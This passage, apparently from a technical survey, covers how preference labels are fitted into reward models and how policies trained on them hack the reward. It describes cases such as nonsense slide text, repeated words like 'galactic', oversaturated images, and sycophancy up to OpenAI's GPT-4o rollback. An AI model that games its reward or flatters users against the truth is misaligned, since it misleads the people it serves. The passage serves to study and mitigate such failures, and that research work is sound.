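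An annotator who gives the same verdict when asked again can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another supportive, and both will pass a repeat test. An annotator who wrongly believes that hot water is good for wine stains will pass too. The first problem needs clearer instructions and the second needs a fact check, and no way of averaging the votes can replace either.

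### Adding context to the prompt

Some disagreement arises because annotators imagine different users. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added follow-up questions and answers to vague queries such as "Is coffee good for you?", specifying, for example, that the user has hypertension. Three people judged each pair of responses, and the researchers measured the share of verdicts that matched the majority.

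In the cleanest comparison, the answers were fixed and only the judges saw the context. Across three pairs of language models, agreement rose from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74%, but none of these increases was statistically significant. When the language models also saw the context before answering, one of the three increases, from 66% to 75%, was significant. The starting figures are close to chance, because three people choosing at random, each picking a tie one time in ten, would score about 69%.

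If context resolves a disagreement, the trainer should include it in the reward model's input. A pooled six-to-four vote might split into a nearly unanimous vote for one answer when the user is in a hurry and for the other when the user has an expensive shirt. Within each context, majority labels and averages would almost agree. But context can also show that two answers are about equally good. When context was added and the answers stayed the same, the share of majority verdicts that were ties rose from 4% to 18% for one pair of language models, which favours a fit that can learn from ties.

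Missing context can't explain all disagreement, because the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had asked the questions themselves and still changed their minds roughly a third of the time.

### Looking for groups

If disagreement reflects real differences in preference, it should follow a pattern. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports that gender, age and politics influence how people judge socially charged material, but do not consistently explain disagreement on tasks such as judging sentiment. Even where groups differ on average, group membership is a poor predictor of an individual's choices.

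Differences in agreement between topics are weaker evidence. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.50 on law and 0.48 on science, but 0.37 on daily life and 0.35 on the arts. Differences in taste would produce this pattern, but so would pairs of arts reports that happened to be closer in quality.

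A better check is whether a person's verdicts on some pairs predict her verdicts on others. If the four annotators who wanted the longer answer about wine also choose longer answers about coffee and candle wax, they prefer detail, whatever their age or politics. A developer who can identify such users has good reason to train separate reward functions. A developer who must give everyone the same answer can still use the average, or penalise answers that one group strongly dislikes. If different people make up the minority each time, and annotators do not repeat their own verdicts, the majority label is not overriding any group's stable preference.

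## Whether small score differences are safe once a policy is trained on them

When raters disagree about a pair of responses, an averaging fit gives the two responses similar scores. Defenders of this fit expect a policy to gain little by exploiting the small difference, but whether they are right depends on the training algorithm. If the KL penalty is weak, the policy can learn to produce the slightly higher-scoring response almost every time. One popular algorithm also discards most of the information about the size of the difference.

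### What a KL penalty does to a gap

Under a KL penalty, the best policy reweights the starting model's answers by $e^{r/\beta}$. The proof starts from the objective for a single prompt:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Write the reweighted policy as

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}+\beta\ln Z$. Putting this into the objective leaves

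$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The policy affects only the second term, which is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$. $Z$ cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so a score gap of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. If a share $p$ of annotators prefer A, an averaging fit to that pair makes this factor $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$.

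| Source of the gap | Gap | Odds factor, beta = 1 | Odds factor, beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% prefer A | 0.20 | 1.2 | 7 |
| 70% prefer A | 0.85 | 2.3 | 4,800 |
| Hard labels, training stopped at a gap of 3 | 3 | 20 | 10 trillion |

If the starting policy is equally likely to write A or B, and beta, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1, the best policy writes A as often as voters prefer it. With beta at 0.1, it writes A 88% of the time when 55% of voters prefer A, and 99.98% of the time when 70% do. An averaging fit therefore keeps the policy's behaviour close to the vote only if the KL penalty is strong.

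Small score gaps help against rare exploits. Suppose the starting model writes some strange answer once for every million ordinary ones, and the reward model wrongly scores it higher. With beta at 0.1, a gap of 0.85 between the scores raises the strange answer's frequency to about 1 in 200. A gap of 3 makes it ten million times as common as ordinary answers.

But small gaps can add up. Suppose ten habits of style each add 0.2 to the score, and each appears independently in half of the starting model's answers. After training with beta at 0.1, each habit appears in 88% of answers, and the share with all ten rises from 0.1% to 28%.

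### A ceiling on the reward

These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion, but a real run can go wrong before then. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which uses a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward an answer will earn. The policy learns from the difference between the prediction and the actual reward. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the critic's targets vary too widely for it to learn well, so the policy's updates become erratic.

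During training of a policy with 2 billion parameters, reward hacking started once the proxy score passed about 6. When a user asked the finished policy for slides about computer chips in aerospace, its answer began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads".

Their remedy, Preference As Reward, compares each new answer with $M$ reference answers from the starting model and passes each score gap through the logistic function:

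$$r_{\text{PAR}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_m)\big).$$

The result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that an annotator would prefer the new answer to a reference answer, so it can't exceed 1. Widening the gap between the two answers' scores from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while widening it from 6 to 7 adds less than 0.002.

This makes the choice of fit matter less. If B is the reference, a gap of 0.85 gives A a reward of 0.7 and B a reward of 0.5. With beta at 0.1, the odds factor falls from 4,800 to about 7 for that gap, and from ten trillion to about 90 for a gap of 3.

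Fu and colleagues tested the policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of user instructions, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. These are the win rates against the starting model, adjusted for answer length:

| Treatment of the reward | After one pass through the data | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around a running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
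| Rescaling between a running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Averaging the weights of several reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |

All five reached about 70% at their best, so the ceiling kept a good policy from deteriorating rather than producing a better one. This gives a developer more time to stop the run. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, Preference As Reward still prevented deterioration, but rescaling and weight averaging did not. Clipping also limits the reward, but its limits move with the running mean, which may explain why it failed.

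The ceiling gives ambiguous pairs no special protection. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, where it shrinks small gaps near the reference to about a quarter of their size, and a developer can undo that shrinkage by lowering beta. With the beta of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, a 55% preference for a response multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by about 22,000, even after the logistic function. The ceiling therefore can't have worked by keeping the optimal policy close to the starting policy. It more likely worked by making the critic steadier.

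One of their measurements supports trusting small gaps more than large ones. For the methods that only reshape the reward, the predicted preference over the reference agreed well with DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 (a gap of 1.4). Beyond that, the actual win rate dropped.

### The same gap on different prompts

A single beta suits every prompt only if a score gap of a given size means the same thing on every prompt. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored 100 answers to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with the answers' ranks. The relationship differed from prompt to prompt, so a gap of 0.4 might separate two answers with neighbouring ranks on one prompt and the best from the worst on another.

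The calibrated reward replaces each score with the share of the starting model's answers that score lower, counting a tie as half. "Calibrated" here refers to ranks, not the accuracy of predicted probabilities. Any two reward models that put the answers in the same order give the same calibrated rewards, so the choice between vote shares and majority labels matters only where it changes the order. The largest possible gap between two calibrated rewards is 1, so with beta at 0.1 the odds factor can't exceed about 22,000.

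But ranks exaggerate differences between equally good answers. If 100 answers are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, their calibrated rewards still run from 0 to 1.

Policies trained on calibrated rewards won more often at a given KL distance on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and did about as well as the best alternatives on summaries. Balashankar and colleagues also tested hacking more directly, though without training a policy. They planted a phrase such as "Sure" at the start of preferred answers in the training data, then moved it to the rejected answers in the test data. Calibrated reward models kept more of their accuracy. This is odd because the researchers prove that calibration never reverses the order of two answers to the same prompt, so the gain must come from ties or from some other difference in how they built the models.

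### How group normalisation discards the size of a gap

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic and compares each answer with the others in its group. An answer's advantage determines how strongly training reinforces it. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) gives the formula as

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s+\varepsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Here are four possible groups of answers about the wine stain:

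| Scores of the four answers | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.01, 2.02 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| −3, 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 | 2.17 | −1.73, +0.57, +0.58, +0.58 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The first two groups get the same advantages, although the score gaps in the second are a hundred times as large. If the answers in the first group differ only in how much they hedge, training reinforces hedging as strongly as it reinforces a large improvement in the second. In the third group, one bad answer raises the standard deviation and leaves the other three with almost equal advantages. Small score differences should therefore become more dangerous as the policy improves and stops writing bad answers. The clustering in *Discretizing Reward Models* can protect a policy trained with GRPO because exact ties give no signal.

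*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that when a group has only two answers, only the sign of the gap between their scores affects training. Averaging and majority labels then train the policy identically wherever they agree on the order. In a larger group, an averaging fit can still make a contested difference small relative to an uncontested one, but it can't make a contested prompt count for less than an uncontested prompt.

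A KL penalty doesn't restore the lost information, because GRPO subtracts the penalty after the division. Suppose the policy can write only A or B, writes A with probability $p$, and started at even odds. In a large group, the standard deviation is $\Delta\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If we ignore $\varepsilon$, the pull towards A balances the penalty when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The gap $\Delta$ cancels out of the equation. When beta is below about 1.5, the equation has no solution and the policy moves towards always writing A, whether 55% or 99% of annotators preferred it.

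*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a similar drift in policies that predict random outcomes. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the actual outcome. One answer predicts 70% and another 99%. The 99% answer scores 0.35 higher when the event happens and 3.4 lower when it doesn't, so it scores 0.78 lower on average. With two answers per group, the division makes every win and loss count equally. Seven wins then outweigh three losses, so training favours the 99% answer. In the paper's experiments, the division produced overconfident predictions, and policies trained without it were calibrated.

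If each group's rewards came from one annotator, normalisation would likewise make an emphatic preference count no more than a mild one. A developer who wants the policy to follow the average judgement therefore has to average the annotators' grades before the algorithm normalises them.

### Removing the division

The division also magnifies random error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of noise, the minimum error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so if the standard deviation of the scores shrinks tenfold, the minimum error grows a hundredfold. Consistent with this, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division during training improved both the quality and the variety of the policy's answers with a Bradley-Terry style reward, but made little difference with sparse,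 noise-free rewards.

Leaving out the division can cause other problems. In *GDPO* (2026), small language models learned to call software tools and received separate rewards for correctness and format. With ordinary GRPO, 76% of answers were correctly formatted; without the division, none were. Average accuracy barely changed, from 30.2% to 29.3%. This problem came from combining two rewards, but many developers combine a reward model with other signals.

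Capping the reward helps little if the division that normalises it comes afterwards. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) makes this point about agents that earn a small bonus for predicting their next observation. The total bonus per episode is capped, but normalisation can still turn it into a large advantage.

Pass-or-fail rewards contain no tiny gaps to inflate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that with these rewards, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to the group's standard deviation, so it is largest when half the answers pass. In a group of eight, the smallest standard deviation above zero is 0.33. If a flaw in the reward model makes one answer the only one of the eight to pass, that answer receives an advantage of 2.6.

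### Illusory advantages in image generation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, attribute reward hacking in image generators to normalisation. They trained the generator FLUX.1-dev on groups of eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the score kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

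Both reward models gave similar images nearly equal scores, and the researchers call the large advantages that result "illusory". They show that the update contains a factor of $1/s$, so a small standard deviation inflates it if the differences between scores stay fixed. If all the differences shrink together, the advantages keep their size, as in the first two rows of the table. Normalisation therefore stops the updates from fading when the images are nearly alike, but doesn't make them explode. HPSv2 gave the more tightly clustered scores and led to hacking sooner, which fits this account, although two reward models are too few to establish it.

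Their remedy replaces each image's score with its win rate. A separate model compares every pair in the group, and the reward for image $i$ is the share of the other $G-1$ images that it beats:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(x_i\succ x_j).$$

GRPO then normalises the win rates in the usual way, which leaves part of the problem in place. If ties count as half a win, the first group of answers in the table has win rates of 0, ½, ½ and 1, and the advantages are the same as before. A judge that always picked the slightly darker image would still train the generator to darken its images.

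Win rates do limit the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, one image with an extreme score can have an advantage of up to 2.6, but when win rates rank the images with no ties, the top image gets only 1.5, however far ahead its score was.

Wang and colleagues separated the effect of win rates from the effect of the new judge by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates. Their benchmark measures how well images match 600 prompts:

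| Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 61.3 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 |

The researchers report that the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, and they conclude that the change of objective is the main stabilising factor. However, most of the benchmark improvement came with the new judge. Automatic quality measures also failed to detect the hacking, as the generator trained on HPSv2 improved on all three independent measures while its pictures became oversaturated.

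By contrast, Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking when they trained on text using GRPO with groups of five answers, even with an unbounded reward. The win rate slipped late in training, but so did the proxy score. They attribute the lack of hacking to GRPO not using a critic. The kind of output may also matter, because Wang and colleagues started all eight images for a prompt from the same random noise, which makes near-identical images more likely.

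### The cost of too little variance

A developer can't make gaps ever smaller without a price. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the answers that the policy writes to a prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, shifting probability from one answer to another barely changes the average reward, so training has almost nothing to follow. They prove that the time needed to raise quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

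$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}.$$

Halving every gap between scores cuts the variance to a quarter and raises this lower bound by 59%. The proof assumes exact gradients, which no real training run has, so the researchers also tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They treated an existing reward model's scores as the true quality. They then trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of answers and made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true scores without changing their order.

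The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.11, and it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate proxies did. The five trained proxies had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, and the deliberately squeezed one strongly influences them.

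For the first few passes, training on some proxies improved true quality more than training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell because of hacking. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not the largest rise in true quality. High variance makes a policy learn faster, whether or not what it learns improves true quality.

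Most of these runs used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does, which enlarges the gaps when the scores are close together. That would hide much of the slowdown, and it is also why small gaps give no protection under GRPO.

### Where the variance comes from

Although ties also reduce variance, they mostly don't conflict with Razin and colleagues' result once we separate variance that reflects quality from variance that doesn't.

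Suppose half the policy's answers are bad and average a score of 0, while the other half are good and average 2. Within each half, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 for reasons unrelated to quality. The total variance is $1+0.25=1.25$, and a fifth of it is spurious. Halving every score difference reduces the variance to 0.31, but a fifth of that is still spurious. Giving equally good answers the same score instead leaves a variance of 1, all of which reflects quality, and raises the lower bound on training time by only 8%.

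Once the policy writes only good answers, the variance in their scores is 0.25, and all of it is spurious. GRPO divides score differences by the standard deviation of the scores, so it trains on these spurious differences as strongly as on real ones. If the answers are given tied scores instead, the variance falls to zero and training stops, as it should.

An averaging fit doesn't necessarily shrink score gaps selectively. In *Diverging Preferences*, it roughly halved the gaps on agreed and contested pairs alike. Smaller gaps slow training, and a developer who compensates by raising the learning rate and lowering beta loses the protection that the smaller gaps provided. Iterative Data Smoothing is more selective because it shrinks gaps mainly where there are few verdicts.

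### Which fit is safer under which algorithm

| Training method | Safer fit | Derived | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of $n$ answers | Neither, if both give the same order | Only the order counts | Fang and colleagues found similar results for vote shares and majority labels |
| KL penalty without normalisation | Averaging, especially with a large beta | Smaller gaps change the odds less | Fang and colleagues saw rapid hacking with majority labels, but the two rewards may have differed in scale |
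| PPO with Preference As Reward | Averaging, by a smaller margin | The ceiling compresses large gaps from either fit | The ceiling delayed hacking, but Fu and colleagues did not compare fits |
| GRPO with normalisation | Exact ties between equally good answers | The division cancels the overall size of the gaps | Viswanathan and colleagues found that clustering often helped and sometimes made no clear difference |

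A developer who uses GRPO with a learned reward model may therefore gain little from switching from majority labels to vote shares alone. She could also stop dividing by the standard deviation, which keeps small gaps small but needs care if she combines several rewards. Or she could keep the division and make equally good answers tie, at the risk of putting a class boundary in the wrong place. None of these experiments varied both the fit to the labels and the normalisation, so they don't test the prediction from the formulas that averaging helps without normalisation and loses its advantage with it.

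## How much reward hacking no fit to the labels can prevent

Suppose a user writes that hot water is best for a wine stain and asks how hot it should be. One answer suggests 60 degrees, and another explains that hot water can set the stain. Nine of ten annotators prefer the first answer because it is friendlier and does what the user asked. Both the average judgement and the most common judgement favour the bad advice, so a distributional reward model would help only if the developer let the one dissenter outweigh the nine. Fitting the average judgement gives the bad advice a reward lead of 2.2, while fitting majority labels gives it a lead that grows without limit. With a beta of 0.1, even the smaller lead multiplies the odds of the bad advice by about 3.5 billion.

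Examples like this support the view that the choice between mean and mode is secondary. If annotators share a bias, every reward model fitted to their verdicts will reproduce it. If the policy writes an answer unlike any that annotators judged, the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Policy training then favours whichever answers the reward model overrates most. Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in their gold score to unfamiliar answers.

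The fit still matters to some extent. Fang and colleagues trained two reward models on the same votes and reported rapid hacking only with the one fit to majority labels. But a developer who chose the better fit would still have to deal with the errors both fits share.

### From biased votes to a sycophantic policy

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's belief even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the votes becomes a change in the policy's behaviour. For a prompt that contains a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct her. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average over the correcting ones. Since the best policy reweights every answer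 by $e^{r/\beta}$, the share that agrees after training is

$$p'=\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0},$$

which is higher than $p$ whenever $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$.

Suppose there is one answer of each kind and six of ten annotators prefer the agreeing one, so an averaging fit gives it a reward 0.41 higher. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, the trained policy agrees 27% of the time with a beta of 1 and 94% of the time with a beta of 0.1. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident enough in its knowledge that it almost never agrees. That holds only under mild optimisation, since with a beta of 0.1 a starting rate of 0.1% still rises to about 5%.

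The gap in average score between agreeing and correcting answers comes from the annotators' votes. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce those votes exactly, the gap equals the log-odds that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer, averaged over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting answer. Under weak optimisation, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average score and falls if correcting answers do.

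A reward learned by averaging log-odds can penalise agreement even when annotators usually prefer it. Suppose 80% of the agreeing answers are gentle flattery, which annotators prefer to a correction 70% of the time. The other 20% give dangerous advice, which annotators prefer to a correction only 2% of the time. Annotators then choose agreement in 56% of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.85 for the flattery and −3.9 for the dangerous advice, and their weighted average is −0.10, so the learned reward penalises agreement on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when annotators choose agreement almost every time, if they reject a few agreeing answers strongly enough.

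The penalty gives little protection in practice, because the policy can stop giving dangerous advice and still flatter the user. If every correction has the same score, agreement in this example falls only when beta is above about 17. With a beta of 0.1 and even starting odds, more than 99.9% of the trained policy's answers agree with the user.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often three public reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made agreement more common, and on the others it made agreement rarer. The larger reward models did no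 better than the smallest. Part of the gap in scores may reflect style, because the researchers produced the agreeing answers by telling a language model to support the user, which may also have made them warmer or more confident.

Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above its starting rate is $\beta\ln(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if $m_0$ is larger. In the six-to-four example, it is 0.41, which cancels the lead exactly. They did not train a policy with this penalty. Applying it requires detecting agreement and knowing that the user is wrong, and preference labels don't provide the information to do either.

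### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI met this problem in a released product. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Among other changes, it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

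These ratings came from the people who had written the prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this increases sycophancy, because a user who believes something false will tend to favour an answer that confirms it. They have not tested this, but it would explain why adding user ratings could make a model more agreeable.

The episode is much weaker evidence about how to fit labels. A thumbs-up is one person's verdict on one answer, so there is no split vote to average or settle by majority. OpenAI did not report how it turned the ratings into rewards, and it did not compare alternatives. It said the update changed the balance between reward signals, along with several other things. If users generally gave higher ratings to answers that agreed with them, an averaging fit would have learned to reward agreement too. OpenAI also said the small number of users who tried the update before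 release had liked it, so asking more users for the same kind of rating might not have exposed the problem.

### Good and bad luck in single verdicts

Some labels are wrong by chance. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways this can harm a policy when an answer appears in few comparisons. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer may win by luck, so the policy learns to write it. In Type II reward hacking, a good answer may lose by luck, so the policy stops writing it, even if the starting model already wrote it often.

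A poor answer can benefit from luck, as with the advice in rhyming couplets, which annotators compared only once. A good answer can also lose by chance, and training can then be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the starting model usually gives a short answer with a warning about hot water, but the training data comes from other models and contains that kind of answer only once. If the annotator happens to choose the other answer, training pushes the policy away from the good answer it usually gave.

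Rashidinejad and Tian prove that DPO and several related methods, which train a policy directly on comparisons, can make both errors. In their examples, which have three possible answers and true rewards between 0 and 1, the policy has about a 10% chance of losing more than 0.15 of reward through an overrated answer, or more than 0.1 through an underrated one. Several of the methods penalise movement away from the starting model, but the penalty does not prevent either error.

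Softer labels shrink both errors because they cap the score gap that a single wrong verdict can create. Zhu and colleagues' smoothing can even erase an untrustworthy verdict almost completely. This works well for the good answer that lost by luck, because the policy then keeps writing it as often as the starting model did. It helps less with the poor answer that won by luck. That answer keeps a middling score that may still be higher than the scores of equally poor answers that annotators have judged many times.

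Lowering the scores of rarely judged answers would protect more against answers that won by luck, but it would also lower the scores of good answers that are rare. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore use a cautious training objective for overrated answers and labels that change during training for underrated ones. Together these beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 11.5 on Arena-Hard, but the combined result doesn't show how much the changing labels contributed.

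More verdicts on the same pair make both kinds of bad luck rarer, whichever fit the developer uses.

### Reward models that make the same mistake

Before 2026, a popular defence against errors of this kind was to train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different scores to a policy's later answers. Combining the models reduced hacking, and reduced it more when they came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training. But some hacks remained because all the combined models made the same mistake.

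In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured how well disagreement within an ensemble reveals errors. They trained five models on separate sets of prompts, using labels from another language model. On new comparisons, the ensemble was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth of cases where its members agreed most, and 59.4% of the time in the tenth where they disagreed most.

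Disagreement among the five models is therefore a useful warning, but most errors occur outside the most disputed tenth. That tenth had an error rate of 40.6%, compared with 24.3% overall, so it contained only about a sixth of all errors. A penalty for disagreement would have little effect on many of the rest. Training the models on separate prompts also doesn't protect against a bias in the source of the labels, because all five share that source.

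Formenti and colleagues use disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next. One policy writes answers on which the ensemble should agree, and another writes alternatives meant to make it disagree. After the policies were trained, the share of their comparisons that were errors caught by the disagreement threshold rose from 4.4% to 9.6%. The total error rate fell from 34.3% to 19.4%, but the threshold still missed about half of the remaining errors. The researchers have not tested whether labelling the comparisons they found makes the ensemble harder to hack.

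Their ensemble consists of preference models, which take two answers together and predict which one people would prefer. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, a preference model doesn't have to give each answer a single score. Formenti and colleagues offer a heuristic argument, not an experimental result, that preference models are easier to hack. One possible reason is that they learn less about each pair of answers from comparisons of other pairs. With 100 answers, a Bradley-Terry model has to learn 99 score gaps, while an unrestricted preference model has to learn 4,950 separate probabilities, one for each pair. If a Bradley-Terry model learns from annotators to rank A above B and B above C, it must also rank A above C, while the unrestricted model could still predict anything for A and C. In practice a neural network makes similar predictions for similar answers, so the difference is smaller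 than these counts suggest.

A reward model restricted to one score per answer can mispredict the vote when groups have different priorities. A more flexible model would remove that error but might leave more predictions for a policy to exploit.

### Features that are easier to learn than quality

If 80% of the winning answers are longer than the losing ones, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always preferring the longer answer. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that when a feature such as length or formatting always accompanies quality, the data can't show which of the two caused annotators' choices. Changing the labels from votes to averages doesn't separate the two.

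Their solution creates new comparisons from existing answers. If the prompt is about wine stains, an answer about wine stains should beat one about tax returns, however long or well formatted the tax answer is. If both answers are about something else, the pair counts as a tie. The reward model learns not to reward length or bold type on their own. This raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 80.6% to 84.2%. After adjustment for length, a DPO policy trained with the improved model's preferences won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary model's preferences.

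The method needs both the new data and a fit that can learn from ties. But it only targets features that don't depend on the prompt. Whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said, so these comparisons would not remove a reward for sycophancy. Liu and colleagues also keep the original comparisons, in which annotators may have preferred longer answers just for their length.

### How the amount of data limits the gain

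Even unbiased labels can support only a limited improvement. Aouad and colleagues model the true qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ the maximum KL divergence from the starting policy. The expected gain in true quality is then at most

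$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term follows from the number of answers compared. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contains no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those $2pM$. The expected maximum of $2pM$ normal draws grows only as $\sqrt{\log(2pM)}$.

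The proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly, so the limit applies however the developer fits the reward model. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 37%, and doubling it from its value at 600 would take about a trillion. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, moving further from the starting policy can't raise the limit and only gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

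In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and smaller reward models learned from them. Aouad and colleagues then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest true quality it achieved. For a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for $\ln M$ and 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$. The pattern also held when they drew the labels at random from Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

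The choice of fit still matters, because the limit is on the best gain that the data could support. A poor fit can fall well short of that gain or cause quality to decline after its peak. The theory assumes that judging one answer reveals nothing about the quality of others, although real reward models generalise between similar answers. The experiments did not include human annotators or policy training.

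### Penalties written during training

A developer who can't anticipate which errors a policy will exploit can watch for them during training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on counselling replies and short stories. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's answers along with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller model checks every later answer against the current list. The reward is the original score minus 0.5 for each penalty that applies.

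The reward model for counselling learned from psychologists' preferences. When it was the only source of reward, its score kept rising while the policy's result on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. With the evolving penalties, the benchmark result peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The story-writing runs followed the same pattern. The language model that judged the counselling benchmark had also written the penalties, so it might have favoured policies that avoided the habits they targeted. But two other judges also scored the policy trained with penalties higher.

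Some of the hacks seem unrelated to any preference annotators could have had. Without penalties, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay". A single reply that begins this way is harmless, so an annotator who judges replies one at a time has no reason to object. The problem is the repetition across replies, which can't be detected from any average or majority of separate judgments. Letting the reward model see several turns of a conversation did not solve it.

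Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which an answer with none of the discovered habits beat an answer with at least one, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%). This one round of new data dealt with known exploits, but a policy trained against the new reward model soon began hacking again, mostly in different ways.

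The training algorithm did not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so the normalisation in standard GRPO can't have caused the hacking. The language model can only write a penalty after a habit has appeared, and checking every answer adds to the cost of training. The policy could also learn to exploit the model that checks the answers.

### Which causes the choice of fit can address

| Cause of hacking | Effect of the fit | What else can help |
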